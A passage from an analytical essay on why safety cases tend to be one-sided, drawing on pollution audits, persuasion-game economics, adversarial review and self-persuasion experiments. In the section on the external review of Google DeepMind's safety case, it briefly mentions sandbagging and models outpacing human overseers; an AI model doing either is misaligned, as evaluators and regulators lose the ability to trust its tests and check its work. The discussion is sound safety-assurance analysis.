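The developer in this example reports every result, and the regulator knows how lenient the test is and ends up with an accurate belief. The slant is entirely in the choice of test, so it is hard to tell from an innocent gap. An Author D might suspect that a failing battery would make the insulin pump give an overdose, and for that reason never test one. D's laboratory records would show the same seven tests as the records of Author A, who never thought of the battery. Missing tests are therefore poor evidence for the framing account, since an author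 who gains from approval has a reason not to run them.

The model assumes that the regulator knows which test the developer chose and that the developer can't falsify the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think these assumptions fit drug trials well, because companies must submit the design to the American regulator in advance. They show that the outcome would be the same if the developer could withhold the result but not falsify it, because a regulator who knows that a test took place can treat silence as a failure.

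Safety cases fit the model less well because a developer can often try a test privately and never mention it. But Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of passing on information would gain the developer more if the regulator reasons correctly, so 80% is the maximum in the example. A developer could exceed it only if the regulator overrated the evidence, for instance by mistaking a lenient test for a strict one.

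### Working towards approval

Leveson is the main proponent of the framing account, but her testimony also supports the incentive account. In the *NYTimes* thread, she wrote that some of the American companies pushing for safety cases wanted "to get around the rigorous procedural standards" that already applied to them. She said they seemed to think they could write whatever they liked in a safety case and so save time and money on hazard analysis, and that most were in industries with a poor safety culture.

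If she is right, the strategy begins before anyone writes a safety case, when companies lobby for the regime that gives them the most control over the evidence. But she offered this only as personal experience. She heard it from officials, company lawyers and engineers who called her because of her paper against safety cases, and people with complaints about safety cases were probably more likely to call.

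Tracy White replied that anybody who thinks a safety case replaces regulation is ignorant of its purpose. Les Chambers, who wrote the underground railway's safety case, said that his project had to follow highly prescriptive standards, which required a safety case among other things. Both were describing regimes they had worked under, but an American company might hope for a laxer one.

In *Misuse of safety cases*, Ello Weits and Stefano Stanghellini describe a less cynical way for approval to shape the work. Both manage safety on railway signalling projects, Weits at the firm Movares and Stanghellini at the manufacturer Alstom. They think a safety case should summarise safety work that engineers would do anyway. In practice, they say, people often do the work the safety case requires, when it requires it. The case and its independent assessment become "a kind of final exam", which a team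 may be tempted to prepare for lightly. If the customer or the assessor asks for evidence late in the project, the team is tempted to supply the minimum, and it doesn't always do work that nobody asks for.

Approval can also discourage improvements, because changing an approved system may mean revising the safety case and repeating the assessment. In one of their examples, engineers made a minor error in calculating approach distances, so signalling operators were allowed to cancel a route manually only if they knew that no train was moving towards it. The restriction stayed in place for a long time because the project chose not to update the system.

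Weits and Stanghellini say they simplified their examples and exaggerated their argument. They blame early optimism and the customer's limited view of the supplier's processes, rather than greed. In their account, a safety case can come out one-sided without anyone being deceptive. Engineers do the work that earns approval and put off the rest. If the neglected work would have revealed a danger, there is no adverse evidence to leave out, so whoever wrote the case could sincerely call it fair.

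### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

To test whether rewards cause the slant, an experimenter would have to change the rewards and see whether the documents change. Nobody seems to have done this with safety cases, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did it with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute had to submit an audit to the state regulator every year. Each plant chose and paid its audit firm. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and filed a report in a standard format. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors but mostly only skimmed the reports because it believed they were too inaccurate to use. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. The researchers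 estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group the old system continued. In the other they changed several things together:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
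- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made repeat visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could check how truthful the ordinary audits were. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' figures fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings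 as within the limits.

Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%. But for airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings were still in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit when it audited under the new system, so the new system had not simply attracted more honest firms. When the researchers instead compared each firm's readings with the repeat readings, the difference was in the same direction but less certain.

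About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for plants far above the limit, so an honest report put those plants at the greatest risk. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment of auditors. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that the regulator also adopted fees set in advance.

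### What the audits say about safety cases

Under both systems, auditors filled in the same form and measured the same pollutants against the same limits. The systems differed in who chose the auditors, who paid them, how much they were paid, and whether anyone checked their work. If a document's format or the question it answered had caused the slant, the reports should have been about equally slanted under both systems.

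The false readings also look more like strategic advocacy than sincere bias. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors had fabricated data to make plants look narrowly compliant, and a biased but honest auditor might misread a measurement but would not invent one.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement was due to pay. The researchers introduced the changes together, and checking can make a sincere but careless auditor more careful. The pollution levels reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that pay had an effect of its own, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so there was no randomly chosen group without the bonus for comparison.

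Pollution audits resemble safety cases in that the regulated company pays for the document, the regulator who receives it knows less than the company, and an unfavourable document can seriously harm the company. But the Gujarat experiment is hard to apply directly to safety cases. A college can show that a pollution auditor was wrong by repeating the reading within a couple of weeks. No similar check exists for a claim that a rare accident is very unlikely, so someone who slants a safety case is less likely to be exposed. For that reason, the slant in safety cases could be worse than in Gujarat's audits.

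Gujarat's auditors also differ from developers who write their own safety cases. The auditors were outsiders, and the researchers could remove their stake in the result by changing who paid them. A developer keeps its stake however it pays the staff who write the case, because it still wants to sell the system. The auditors are more like consultants who write cases for a client, or independent assessors whom the developer hires.

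The audits also didn't begin with a claim that the plant was clean, whereas a safety case begins with a claim that the system is safe. The experiment shows that rewards can produce a severe slant without such a claim, but not whether the claim would add to the slant. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and they followed the system for only two years.

### Piper Alpha and the cost of compliance

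Leveson suggested in a paper on certification that government interest in this style of regulation often followed pressure from the companies being certified. Wilkinson, in a review of the paper, replies that this is wrong about the history of offshore oil regulation. After explosions on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended safety cases because he concluded that prescriptive rules alone were not enough. Wilkinson says the decision was based on effectiveness, not cost or politics, and adds that rule-makers could never have kept up with changes in technology.

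Wilkinson also denies that compliance was "a cheap and easy exercise", because companies had to take far more responsibility for managing their own risks. The Vectra review, which he cites, found that some companies questioned whether safety cases were worth the money. It also found one or two suggestions that the cost could make it uneconomic to keep operating. Wilkinson worked for the British regulator from 1991 to 2001 and later advised oil and gas companies, so he knows the regime well but has some reason to defend it.

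His history is good evidence that the oil industry did not invent safety cases to make its own life easier, but it is weaker evidence of how companies behave once safety cases are required. Cullen's motives don't affect what an operator gains from approval, and an operator that has spent heavily on a safety case has, if anything, more reason to want it accepted. A regime can also loosen after its founding. Steinzor points out that in 2005 the British regulator lengthened the interval between reviews of a safety case from three years to five, and stopped requiring companies to resubmit a case for explicit approval during the life of a facility.

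Wilkinson's point about cost counts against the American companies in Leveson's story if they expected the British regime to save them money, but they may have expected something else. Writing whatever they like in a safety case is cheap only if nobody challenges it, and Wilkinson himself says that British and Australian regulators seemed to have higher status and better pay than American ones, at least in the past.

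### Conscientious engineers and the price of an accident

The view that every author is a hired advocate doesn't describe the many careful engineers who write safety cases and would be horrified to cause a death. At the end of a railway project that employed 50 people for three years, for example, Chambers checked that every entry in the hazard log had evidence of corrective action. He said the rail authority was "pleased and astounded" at the lengths his team had gone to. White gave up a safety claim when the evidence went against it.

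The incentive account doesn't depend on every author being dishonest. In the same thread, Chambers passed on a rule of thumb from computer security that 10% of people will never commit a crime, 10% make a living from crime, and the rest are opportunists. The figures are only folklore, but the audit firms in Gujarat did behave like opportunists, reporting more honestly when they were rewarded for it.

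An honest author may also have little say over the budget, the deadline or the decision to go ahead. Steinzor recounts, from a television documentary, how the manager of BP's Texas City refinery repeatedly travelled to London to ask for relief from cost cuts he thought were dangerous. He once showed his superiors pictures of workers who had died at the refinery. They did not relent, and in March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people. The manager was not writing a safety case, but an engineer writing one could meet the same refusal when asking for more tests.

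Companies pay for accidents too, which ought to discourage them from seeking approval for dangerous systems. In the persuasion model, this changes the developer's choice of test only if the expected loss from approving an unsafe system exceeds the gain. Suppose approval is worth $10 million to the developer, an accident would cost it $500 million, and an unsafe system has a 1% chance of an accident. The expected loss is then $5 million, less than the $10 million gain, so the developer still wants as many unsafe systems approved as possible and picks the same lenient test as before. If the chance of an accident were 3%, the expected loss would be $15 million, and the developer would prefer a test that caught every unsafe system.

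In this model, a developer's fear of accidents does not affect its choice of test until the expected loss from an accident exceeds the gain from approval. Steinzor's preferred remedy would increase that loss by having the American government pursue offshore companies with high-profile lawsuits and criminal charges.

However, the developer chooses a test based on the loss it expects. If the true chance of an accident is 3% but the developer's managers sincerely believe it is 1%, they will choose the lenient test and may be surprised by the consequences. Larger penalties would help only if they outweighed the managers' optimism, and the prospect of a reward may have made the managers optimistic in the first place.

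## The defence that advocacy is harmless if someone argues the other side

A one-sided safety case may do no harm if the decision-maker also hears from someone on the other side. In criminal courts, nobody expects a defence lawyer to give a balanced account of the evidence, because the prosecutor will bring up what the lawyer leaves out. If safety cases can work the same way, it matters much less whether an author left out a failed test through bias or self-interest, since an opponent would raise it either way.

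Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, make this comparison with a court. They don't dispute that authors are partial, and they call the writing of a safety case "an example of motivated reasoning". Their answer is an "epistemic division of labour", in which some people argue that the system is safe and others try to find flaws in the argument. Set out in steps, the defence runs:

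1. The author of a safety case will be partial to the conclusion that the system is safe.
2. A reviewer with the task of finding flaws will be partial the other way.
3. When the two argue, each exposes what the other has left out or misread.
4. So a decision-maker who hears both will be well informed, even though neither was impartial.

Barrett and colleagues write that the opposite biases cancel out, "or at least correct each other to a substantial degree". They describe argument in court as a reliable but imperfect way to reach an accurate verdict, so they don't go as far as calling one-sidedness harmless.

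### Who argues the other side

Wilkinson, the former North Sea regulator, relies on "rigorous challenge" by the regulator itself. His regulator would examine the safety case sceptically, much as a judge would, but he doesn't propose that it set out to prove a platform unsafe, which would be awkward for the body that must also decide whether to accept the case.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) assigns the opposing argument to outside experts, who would write a "risk case" focused on how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. The experts and the developer would answer each other over several rounds, partly in person, and the regulator would decide after weighing the risk case against the developer's safety case. The Nimrod inquiry had used the same name for a document that would replace the safety case, whereas Clymer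 and colleagues would keep both.

The opponent can also come from the developer's side. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose that developers explore a counter-case, a structured argument that the top-level claim is false. They suggest giving the task to a different team, whose viewpoint might lead it to unexpected objections. That team would have the easier job, because one strong defeater is enough to establish a counter-case, while a safety case has to withstand every defeater.

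A calculation by Barrett and colleagues shows how uneven this contest is. They took a small piece of a safety case with seven independent components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole piece, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If a critic lowered confidence in one component to 90%, confidence in the whole piece would fall to about 86%.

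Engineers have already used defeaters to counter confirmation bias on real systems, according to several reports cited in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). Counter-cases are rarer, but Barrett and Bloomfield both worked on *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which contains three. The reviewers set out to show that Google DeepMind's model was not safe to deploy, an approach they credit to Leveson. Their counter-cases make these arguments:

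- The company's tests could not establish that the model lacked dangerous abilities. The tests covered a narrow range of tasks, and the company had not ruled out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.
- The company relied on human oversight without specifying what it consisted of. A model can work faster than an employee and produce more than people can check, and the people checking it get tired or come to trust it too much.
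- The company offered evidence about the model but none about its own organisation and working methods, which regulators in aviation and nuclear power would also expect.

All three challenge the company's justification, and none is meant to prove that the model was dangerous, so they do not amount to a counter-case as Bloomfield and Rushby define it. They could still be enough to stop a deployment where the developer bears the burden of proof, because a regulator can then refuse a system that nobody has shown to be unsafe.

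### When silence gives a developer away

Economists have long studied what a decision-maker can learn from people who want a particular decision. Paul Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) describes what economists call persuasion games, in which sellers influence buyers with information that the buyers can verify, so a seller can withhold evidence but can't fake it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts found that the truth can come out in such games if the decision-maker is sceptical or if the interested parties compete.

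The argument about sceptical decision-makers is called unravelling. Suppose a regulator knows that a developer has tested how the insulin pump handles a failing battery, a restart in the middle of a dose and a button pressed twice. Before seeing any results, the regulator considers zero, one, two and three failures equally likely. The more failures it expects, the tighter the restrictions it will impose. The developer can publish the results or say nothing.

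1. If every developer said nothing, the regulator would expect 1.5 failures, the average. Developers with no failures or one failure would do better to publish.
2. Once they publish, only developers with two or three failures are silent, so the regulator expects 2.5 failures from a silent developer. Those with two failures would now do better to publish as well.
3. That leaves only developers with three failures, and the regulator treats silence as an admission of all three.

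Author B, who hid three failures, would gain nothing from hiding them. The regulator has worked this out without any help from an opponent.

But the regulator has to know that the tests took place. Suppose half of all developers, like Author A, never thought of the three tests. Silence could then mean that a developer has nothing to publish. Developers with two or three failures can hide among the ignorant ones, and the regulator's estimate for a silent developer becomes

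(0.50 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 2.5) / 0.75 ≈ 1.83 failures.

The first term covers the half who ran no tests, whose pumps would fail 1.5 tests on average, and the second covers the quarter who ran the tests and found two or three failures. Two failures is worse than the resulting average of 1.83, so a developer with two now prefers silence and the unravelling stops.

Competition between advocates can work even if the regulator is too trusting to infer anything from missing results. If a developer and a critic want opposite decisions and both have all the test results, any result that could change the decision will help one of them, and that side will publish it. The regulator only has to understand what is published. This is the strongest theoretical support for the defence, but it assumes that the critic already has the test results.

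### Paying people to look on both sides

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that two partisans may find evidence more cheaply than one neutral investigator. In their model, nobody can observe how hard an investigator has searched, so pay can depend only on the decision that follows.

A version of the model applied to the insulin pump shows why. Hospitals already use the pump under supervision. The regulator will allow home use if it sees only evidence of safety, ban the pump if it sees only evidence of danger, and change nothing if it sees both or neither. Searching for either kind of evidence costs K and succeeds with probability x.

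The regulator could ask one neutral investigator to search on both sides, and pay a reward w if the rules change. (A reward for leaving them alone would encourage the investigator to do nothing.) After finding evidence on one side, however, the investigator has a reason to stop, because evidence on the other side would cancel it and lose the reward. Searching on both sides wins the reward with probability 2x(1 − x), and searching on one side wins it with probability x. The second search is worthwhile only if

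w[2x(1 − x) − x] ≥ K, or w ≥ K / (x(1 − 2x)).

If each search costs $10,000 and has a 40% chance of success, the reward has to be $125,000. The investigator would win it 48% of the time, so the regulator would pay $60,000 on average for $20,000 of work. If a search has a 50% chance of success or better, no reward is large enough.

Now suppose the regulator hires two advocates and pays one if it allows home use and the other if it bans the pump. Neither minds finding evidence that ruins the other's chances. Each wins with probability x(1 − x), or 24%, so a reward of about $41,700 for winning covers, on average, the cost of a search. The regulator pays an average total of $20,000 for both searches.

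Paying investigators for the evidence itself may not keep them neutral. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article that allows pay to depend on the information provided, also finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

These results support the defence only if both advocates have enough to gain. A pump developer already gains a great deal from approval, so it doesn't need a reward from the regulator, but a reviewer on a small flat fee has little reason to search hard. Clymer and colleagues want experts to put at least as much effort into risk cases as into safety cases, and suggest that regulators fund organisations to write the risk cases.

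Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber came to a similar view from psychology. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they proposed that human reasoning evolved mainly for argument, so people could persuade others and judge what others tell them. This would explain why people look mostly for support when arguing for their own view but are more demanding about other people's arguments. In a group, this one-sided reasoning can save effort, because each member makes the case for one answer and the others check it.

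Mercier and Sperber expected this to work best among people who disagree but share an interest in finding the right answer. Author A and a critical reviewer could share that interest, but Author B already knows about the pump's failures and wants to keep the reviewer from finding out.

### What the reviewer cannot see

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had to work mainly from published documents, whereas a prosecutor can send the police to search a building. The company clarified the top-level claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers did not have the company's hazard analysis, if one existed, and could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The safety case also didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers wrote their own definition.

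Defenders can reply that this was a poor arrangement and that a regulator could insist on a better one. The reviewers recommend that a developer with confidential evidence state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outsiders under controlled access. Just stating that the evidence exists would help, because the regulator could then become suspicious if the developer refused to show it.

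Precise wording can also make it harder to omit failures. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an author who claims that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually do that if nobody counts the failures, so they would have the author claim N successes in succession "and no other failures". Author B could truthfully claim that the pump passed seven tests, but would have to lie to add that there were no other failures. Some authors who would leave out a result would not lie about it, and a regulator can punish a lie more easily than an omission.

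Giving reviewers enough time and skill is harder. The Google DeepMind review took six people a combined total of about four months of full-time work, for a single round of comments. Andrew Rae, whose summary of the mailing list dispute appears in *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), wrote that safety cases "increase the need for strong adversarial review". He thought that all safety work needs strong review, and he understood Leveson to believe that strict rules reduce the effort this takes. If both are right, a country that replaces strict rules with safety cases will need more from its reviewers.

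Wilkinson complained that Leveson had paid too little attention to the importance of an effective regulator. That is a fair point about Britain and Australia, where he thought the regulators were strong, but it doesn't apply where the regulator lacks the staff or standing to challenge developers.

### Tests that nobody ran

An opponent with full access to the laboratory could expose the failures Author B hid, but Author A hid nothing. A's records show seven tests and seven passes. An author who suspected a problem with the battery and avoided testing it would have the same records.

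Defenders can answer that the opponent's job includes thinking of the missing tests. The opponent can look for them by asking, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, whether each piece of evidence would be just as likely if the claim were false. If the claim is that the pump is safe with a failing battery, the seven ordinary passes would be just as likely if it were false. A reviewer could work this out from the safety case alone, without suspecting the author of anything, and ask for another test.

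Someone still has to think of the battery, though. A reviewer who is looking for dangers is more likely to think of it than an author who pictures the pump working properly, but reviewers with the same training as the author may overlook the same things. The experts on both sides of the Atlantic who reviewed the air traffic control standard all missed the cases that Leveson's group found.

The timing of criticism matters too. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but they observe that these reviewers are typically involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. By then the developer may have finished testing and set a release date. Barrett and colleagues would start earlier, with three rounds of criticism. The safety case's authors first criticise their own argument, then people from elsewhere in the organisation do, and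 finally outsiders do. The authors revise the safety case after each round.

This is a sensible plan, but it brings in the most independent critics last. The authors' colleagues can influence the tests while there is still time, but they work for a company that wants approval. Outsiders would need to join when the developer is choosing its tests, and have the power to add some.

### Why opposite errors may not cancel

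Suppose the pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing its user in a given year. The developer puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and a critic puts it at 1 in 100, so both are wrong by a factor of ten. A regulator who averaged the two figures would get about 1 in 200, which is five times too high. The two sides also may not be equally wrong, and the side with more money may argue better. If neither side has thought of the failing battery, their omissions don't cancel.

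Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, analysed a contest between two people who know all the facts and want opposite decisions. Unlike the parties in a persuasion game, they can misreport the facts, though larger distortions carry larger penalties. The decision-maker learns only part of the truth. Safety cases often involve claims that people can exaggerate with little penalty, such as estimates of how rarely an accident will happen, because nobody can check them for years.

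Leveson's argument against safety cases may also apply to counter-cases. She said that an author can always find evidence of safety, and an opponent can probably always find something to doubt. If a plausible counter-case can be written for every system, a regulator learns as little from the existence of one as from the existence of a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby see a risk that a fully independent counter-case would have a completely different structure and raise irrelevant defeaters. They also warn that too much caution can lead to the rejection of good systems.

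The best reply is that a specific objection can be tested, so nobody has to average anything. When a critic says that the pump gives too much insulin when its battery is failing, an engineer can check. If the critic is right, the developer can fix the pump, and if not, the regulator can ignore the objection. Barrett and colleagues would have authors deal with defeaters this way and record any remaining doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building the counter-case from the safety case, so that each defeater the authors think they have dealt with becomes a claim for the other team to support. This would keep both teams arguing about the same points.

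It would be easy to overstate how far this reply reaches.

The defence works for disputes that a test can settle, such as the one about the battery, but it works less well for questions such as whether ordinary oversight would stop a misaligned AI model. There, the two sides may still disagree after several rounds, and the regulator has to judge between them.

### Approval before the argument ends

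An argument between author and reviewer can inform a decision only if it happens before the decision is made. The outside reviewers published their findings in April 2026, ten months after the date of Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it purely as research. Nobody had asked them to inform that decision, so the delay wasn't their fault. But they acknowledge that AI developers are under intense commercial pressure and would want a quick review. They leave open whether a quicker review is possible and how many rounds it would take.

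The effect of a delay depends on whether the developer can release the system before the argument ends. If not, the developer loses money every week and has a reason to answer questions promptly. If the release goes ahead on schedule, the developer can gain by answering slowly.

Clymer and colleagues propose that auditors keep checking a safety case after approval, and that regulators revoke the approval if new evidence invalidates it. A critic who was too late for the first decision could then influence the next one. Revoking approval can't undo harm that has already happened, and it works only if the developer can still withdraw the system. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't get them back from everyone who has copied them.

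### Who persuades the regulator

A safety case regime often leaves the regulator to judge what counts as a good enough argument. This makes regulatory capture easier, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Outsiders can see whether a regulator enforced a legally required low-battery test for a pump, but if the law requires a convincing safety case, an official under pressure to approve the pump can declare the argument convincing. Appointing someone to argue against the safety case may not help much, since the same official could choose a mild opponent, or listen to a strong one and side with the developer anyway.

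Defenders can point out that companies also lobby for weak rules, and that a fixed list of tests does nothing about a hazard that isn't on it. Both points are true, but everyone can at least read a weak rule. Clymer and colleagues would limit officials' discretion by turning guidelines into hard standards wherever possible. In their example from aviation, a navigation system must estimate an aircraft's position to within 10 nautical miles, with a specified reliability. They also admire some features of the American drug regulator's advisory committees. Outside experts on these committees hold most discussions on the public record and take a formal vote, so an official who wanted to ignore them would have to do so openly.

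Regulators can use both rules and safety cases. Wilkinson notes that Lord Cullen recommended both for the North Sea after the Piper Alpha disaster, and that Britain adopted both. But regulators can write a precise standard only when they know what to measure. They may not know that for a new kind of AI model, and much would still depend on their judgement and independence.

### When the defence holds

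A sceptical regulator can manage without someone arguing the other side if it knows which tests a careful developer would run, treats a missing test as a failure, and can punish false statements. It doesn't need to know why a test is missing, so it can treat a developer who forgot the test the same as one who hid the result. An honest developer who forgot can go back and run it. But few regulators will know this much about a new technology.

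A regulator with less knowledge needs an opponent to the developer who has the developer's records, the money and authority to order further tests, and nothing to gain from approval. The opponent should also have different training from the developer, so they are less likely to overlook the same hazards. The regulator must still be willing and able to check the facts they dispute, and must do so before granting approval.

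The Google DeepMind review met only some of these conditions. The reviewers were independent and had relevant skills, but they lacked the company's internal safety analysis and had no say over deployment. They still found important gaps, so opposed review can be useful even when it doesn't meet all the conditions. But a regulator might assume that nothing important is missing from a safety case because outsiders reviewed it, even though the outsiders had no way to find out. The regulator would then trust a one-sided case more than it would have without any review.

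## Whether arguing for a conclusion changes what the author believes

Author B, who hides the insulin pump's three failures, and Author C, who sincerely discounts them, both want approval. If everyone who argues for a reward is like B, the framing account and the incentive account are competing explanations, because bias explains one-sided cases written by honest authors and reward explains those written by dishonest ones. But if working for approval tends to make people like B sincerely discount the failures, as C does, then a reward can cause a bias, and the two accounts may describe different parts of one process.

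Psychologists and economists have tested this by randomly assigning people a side and then measuring what they privately believe. The experiments used lawsuits, company valuations, investment advice and debates, but not safety cases.

### Learning the side before or after reading the file

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave 94 people the file of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Before bargaining, each person guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded, and earned a bonus for a close guess. Some people learned their side before reading the file, and others afterwards.

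The motorcyclists' guesses exceeded the drivers' by more when people knew their side while reading. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), a later review of such experiments, reports that knowing their side early widened this gap by 0.93 standard deviations and the gap between the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement by 1.09. Both effects are large for psychology.

The timing matters because it separates two kinds of slant. Suppose an experimenter asks engineers how likely the pump is to be safe, and their average answer is e when they have nothing to gain. Other engineers will earn a bonus if the regulator approves the pump. Some of them hear about the bonus after reading the test results but before answering, and the rest hear about it before they read anything. Write k for the exaggeration people knowingly add when they answer, and b for the bias that affects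 their reading. The average answers are then

e with no bonus,

e + k with a bonus announced after reading,

e + k + b with a bonus announced before reading.

A purely strategic engineer reads the evidence honestly and exaggerates at the end, so b is zero and the timing makes no difference. A self-deceiving engineer gives a higher answer if told about the bonus early. If the three averages were 60%, 70% and 85%, the engineers would be adding 10 points knowingly and another 15 through self-deception.

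This separation is imperfect. People who hear about the bonus late can still reinterpret the results from memory, making b look too small. A schemer who hears about it early can read the file looking for useful passages and might then argue better without believing any of it, making b look too large. Paying for accurate guesses reduces the second problem, because a schemer would still know what the file said and would lose money by pretending otherwise. The 1995 experiment used both the timing and the payment, so its result is hard to explain as bluffing.

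The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their role before reading again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis including the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. The effects on beliefs replicated better. Schwardmann and colleagues put them at 0.39 standard deviations for the guesses about the judge and 0.65 for the fair settlement, around half the original size on average. Hippel and Hoeppner called the replication a success, which seems accurate for the direction of the bias but overstated for its effect on bargaining.

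An experiment on financial advice comes closer to the position of someone paid to win approval. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy and colleagues (2020) asked 900 online workers to advise a client on two investments. The advisers would earn a commission for recommending a particular one, and they learned of the commission either before or after looking at the investments. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, the share who believed that the client would prefer the commissioned investment differed by 34 percentage points between the two groups. Their table seems to have the group labels swapped, since they cite the experiment as evidence that advisers persuade themselves. The advisers earned nothing for stating this belief accurately, so some may have stated it to defend their recommendation. But advisers who learned of the commission late had the same recommendation to defend, so this doesn't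 explain the difference between the groups.

The same review includes an experiment by Chen and Gesche (2017) with 99 people, some of whom received a commission for recommending one investment. Those people were later 17 percentage points more likely than the others to choose it for themselves. This resembles asking whether someone who wrote a safety case would let their own child use the pump. A purely strategic adviser would have chosen the better investment.

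### Private valuations after taking a side

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people could argue for one side and then step out of the role. The experimenters put 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a fictitious company and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information. The agents first gave their clients a report on the company's value, then wrote a private one that only the experimenter would see. The experimenters asked the agents to be as impartial as possible in the private report and paid them an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of a valuation by eight professors of accounting and finance.

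The professors had valued the company at $14 million. In private, the sellers' agents put it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. Agents who had been knowingly exaggerating for their clients should have stopped in these private valuations, where exaggeration could only cost them money.

Some agents earned a flat $9. Others earned more if their client got a better price, and a third group could receive up to $10 in future business from the client. The agents' private valuations did not differ significantly by type of pay, and the flat-fee agents were biased too. Moore and colleagues concluded that being accountable to a client influenced the agents' private beliefs more than money did.

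That goes further than the data allow, because the 56 agents were spread over six combinations of side and pay, about nine in each, and the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect of pay. The result for the flat-fee agents is firmer. In a follow-up experiment with another 112 people, every agent was paid a flat $9 and there was still a gap, of $16.5 million against $11.3 million. This gives some support to the framing account, since being given a side can influence belief without any payment for winning. But the agents had been given a client as well as a conclusion, and may have wanted to be loyal to that client. The bias looked smaller among agents who never met their client, though the difference was not statistically significant.

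The agents were partly aware of their bias. In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents thought their role had raised their private valuation by about $0.9 million, but by the paper's calculation they were $2.9 million above the professors. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by $0.1 million, but they were $4.2 million below. So an author may be only partly aware that a case is slanted, and can still be badly wrong after correcting for the bias they recognize.

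Moore and colleagues also studied 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. The auditors read five difficult accounting problems in which they had been hired either by the company concerned or by an outside investor. They approved the company's accounts 29% of the time when working for the company and 21% when working for the investor. Their own valuations also favoured the company more when it was their client, but the difference was not significant. These effects are modest, but the auditors had reason to be on their guard, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm closed after a criminal conviction.

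One objection specific to the agents is that they wrote their private report after a public one, so they may only have wanted to be consistent with it. Moore and colleagues accept that this is possible, but answer that working professionals would feel the same pressure even more strongly. That answer is reasonable for safety cases, since their authors also put their names to a public conclusion, but it leaves open whether people's beliefs change before they have said anything.

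### Lawyers and debaters

Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices*, measured beliefs before anyone had argued. In one of their ten experiments, about 300 people prepared for an election game. Half would manage another player's campaign and half would run against that player, and everyone would earn $5 if their side won. Before writing their advertisements, they saw that the player had cheated on some quiz answers and been honest about others, and they could add or deduct up to five cents for each. On average, the campaign managers added 4.1 cents for honesty and deducted 3.0 for cheating, while the rivals added 3.6 and deducted 4.2.

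Legal training did not prevent lawyers' judgments from shifting toward the side they were assigned. Melnikoff and Strohminger asked 200 lawyers to imagine representing either a man accused of publishing his former employer's trade secrets or the company suing him. Without ever arguing the case, the lawyers then rated how far good and bad deeds reflected the man's true self. Those assigned to the man rated the good deeds about one point higher, and those assigned to the company rated the bad deeds about half a point higher.

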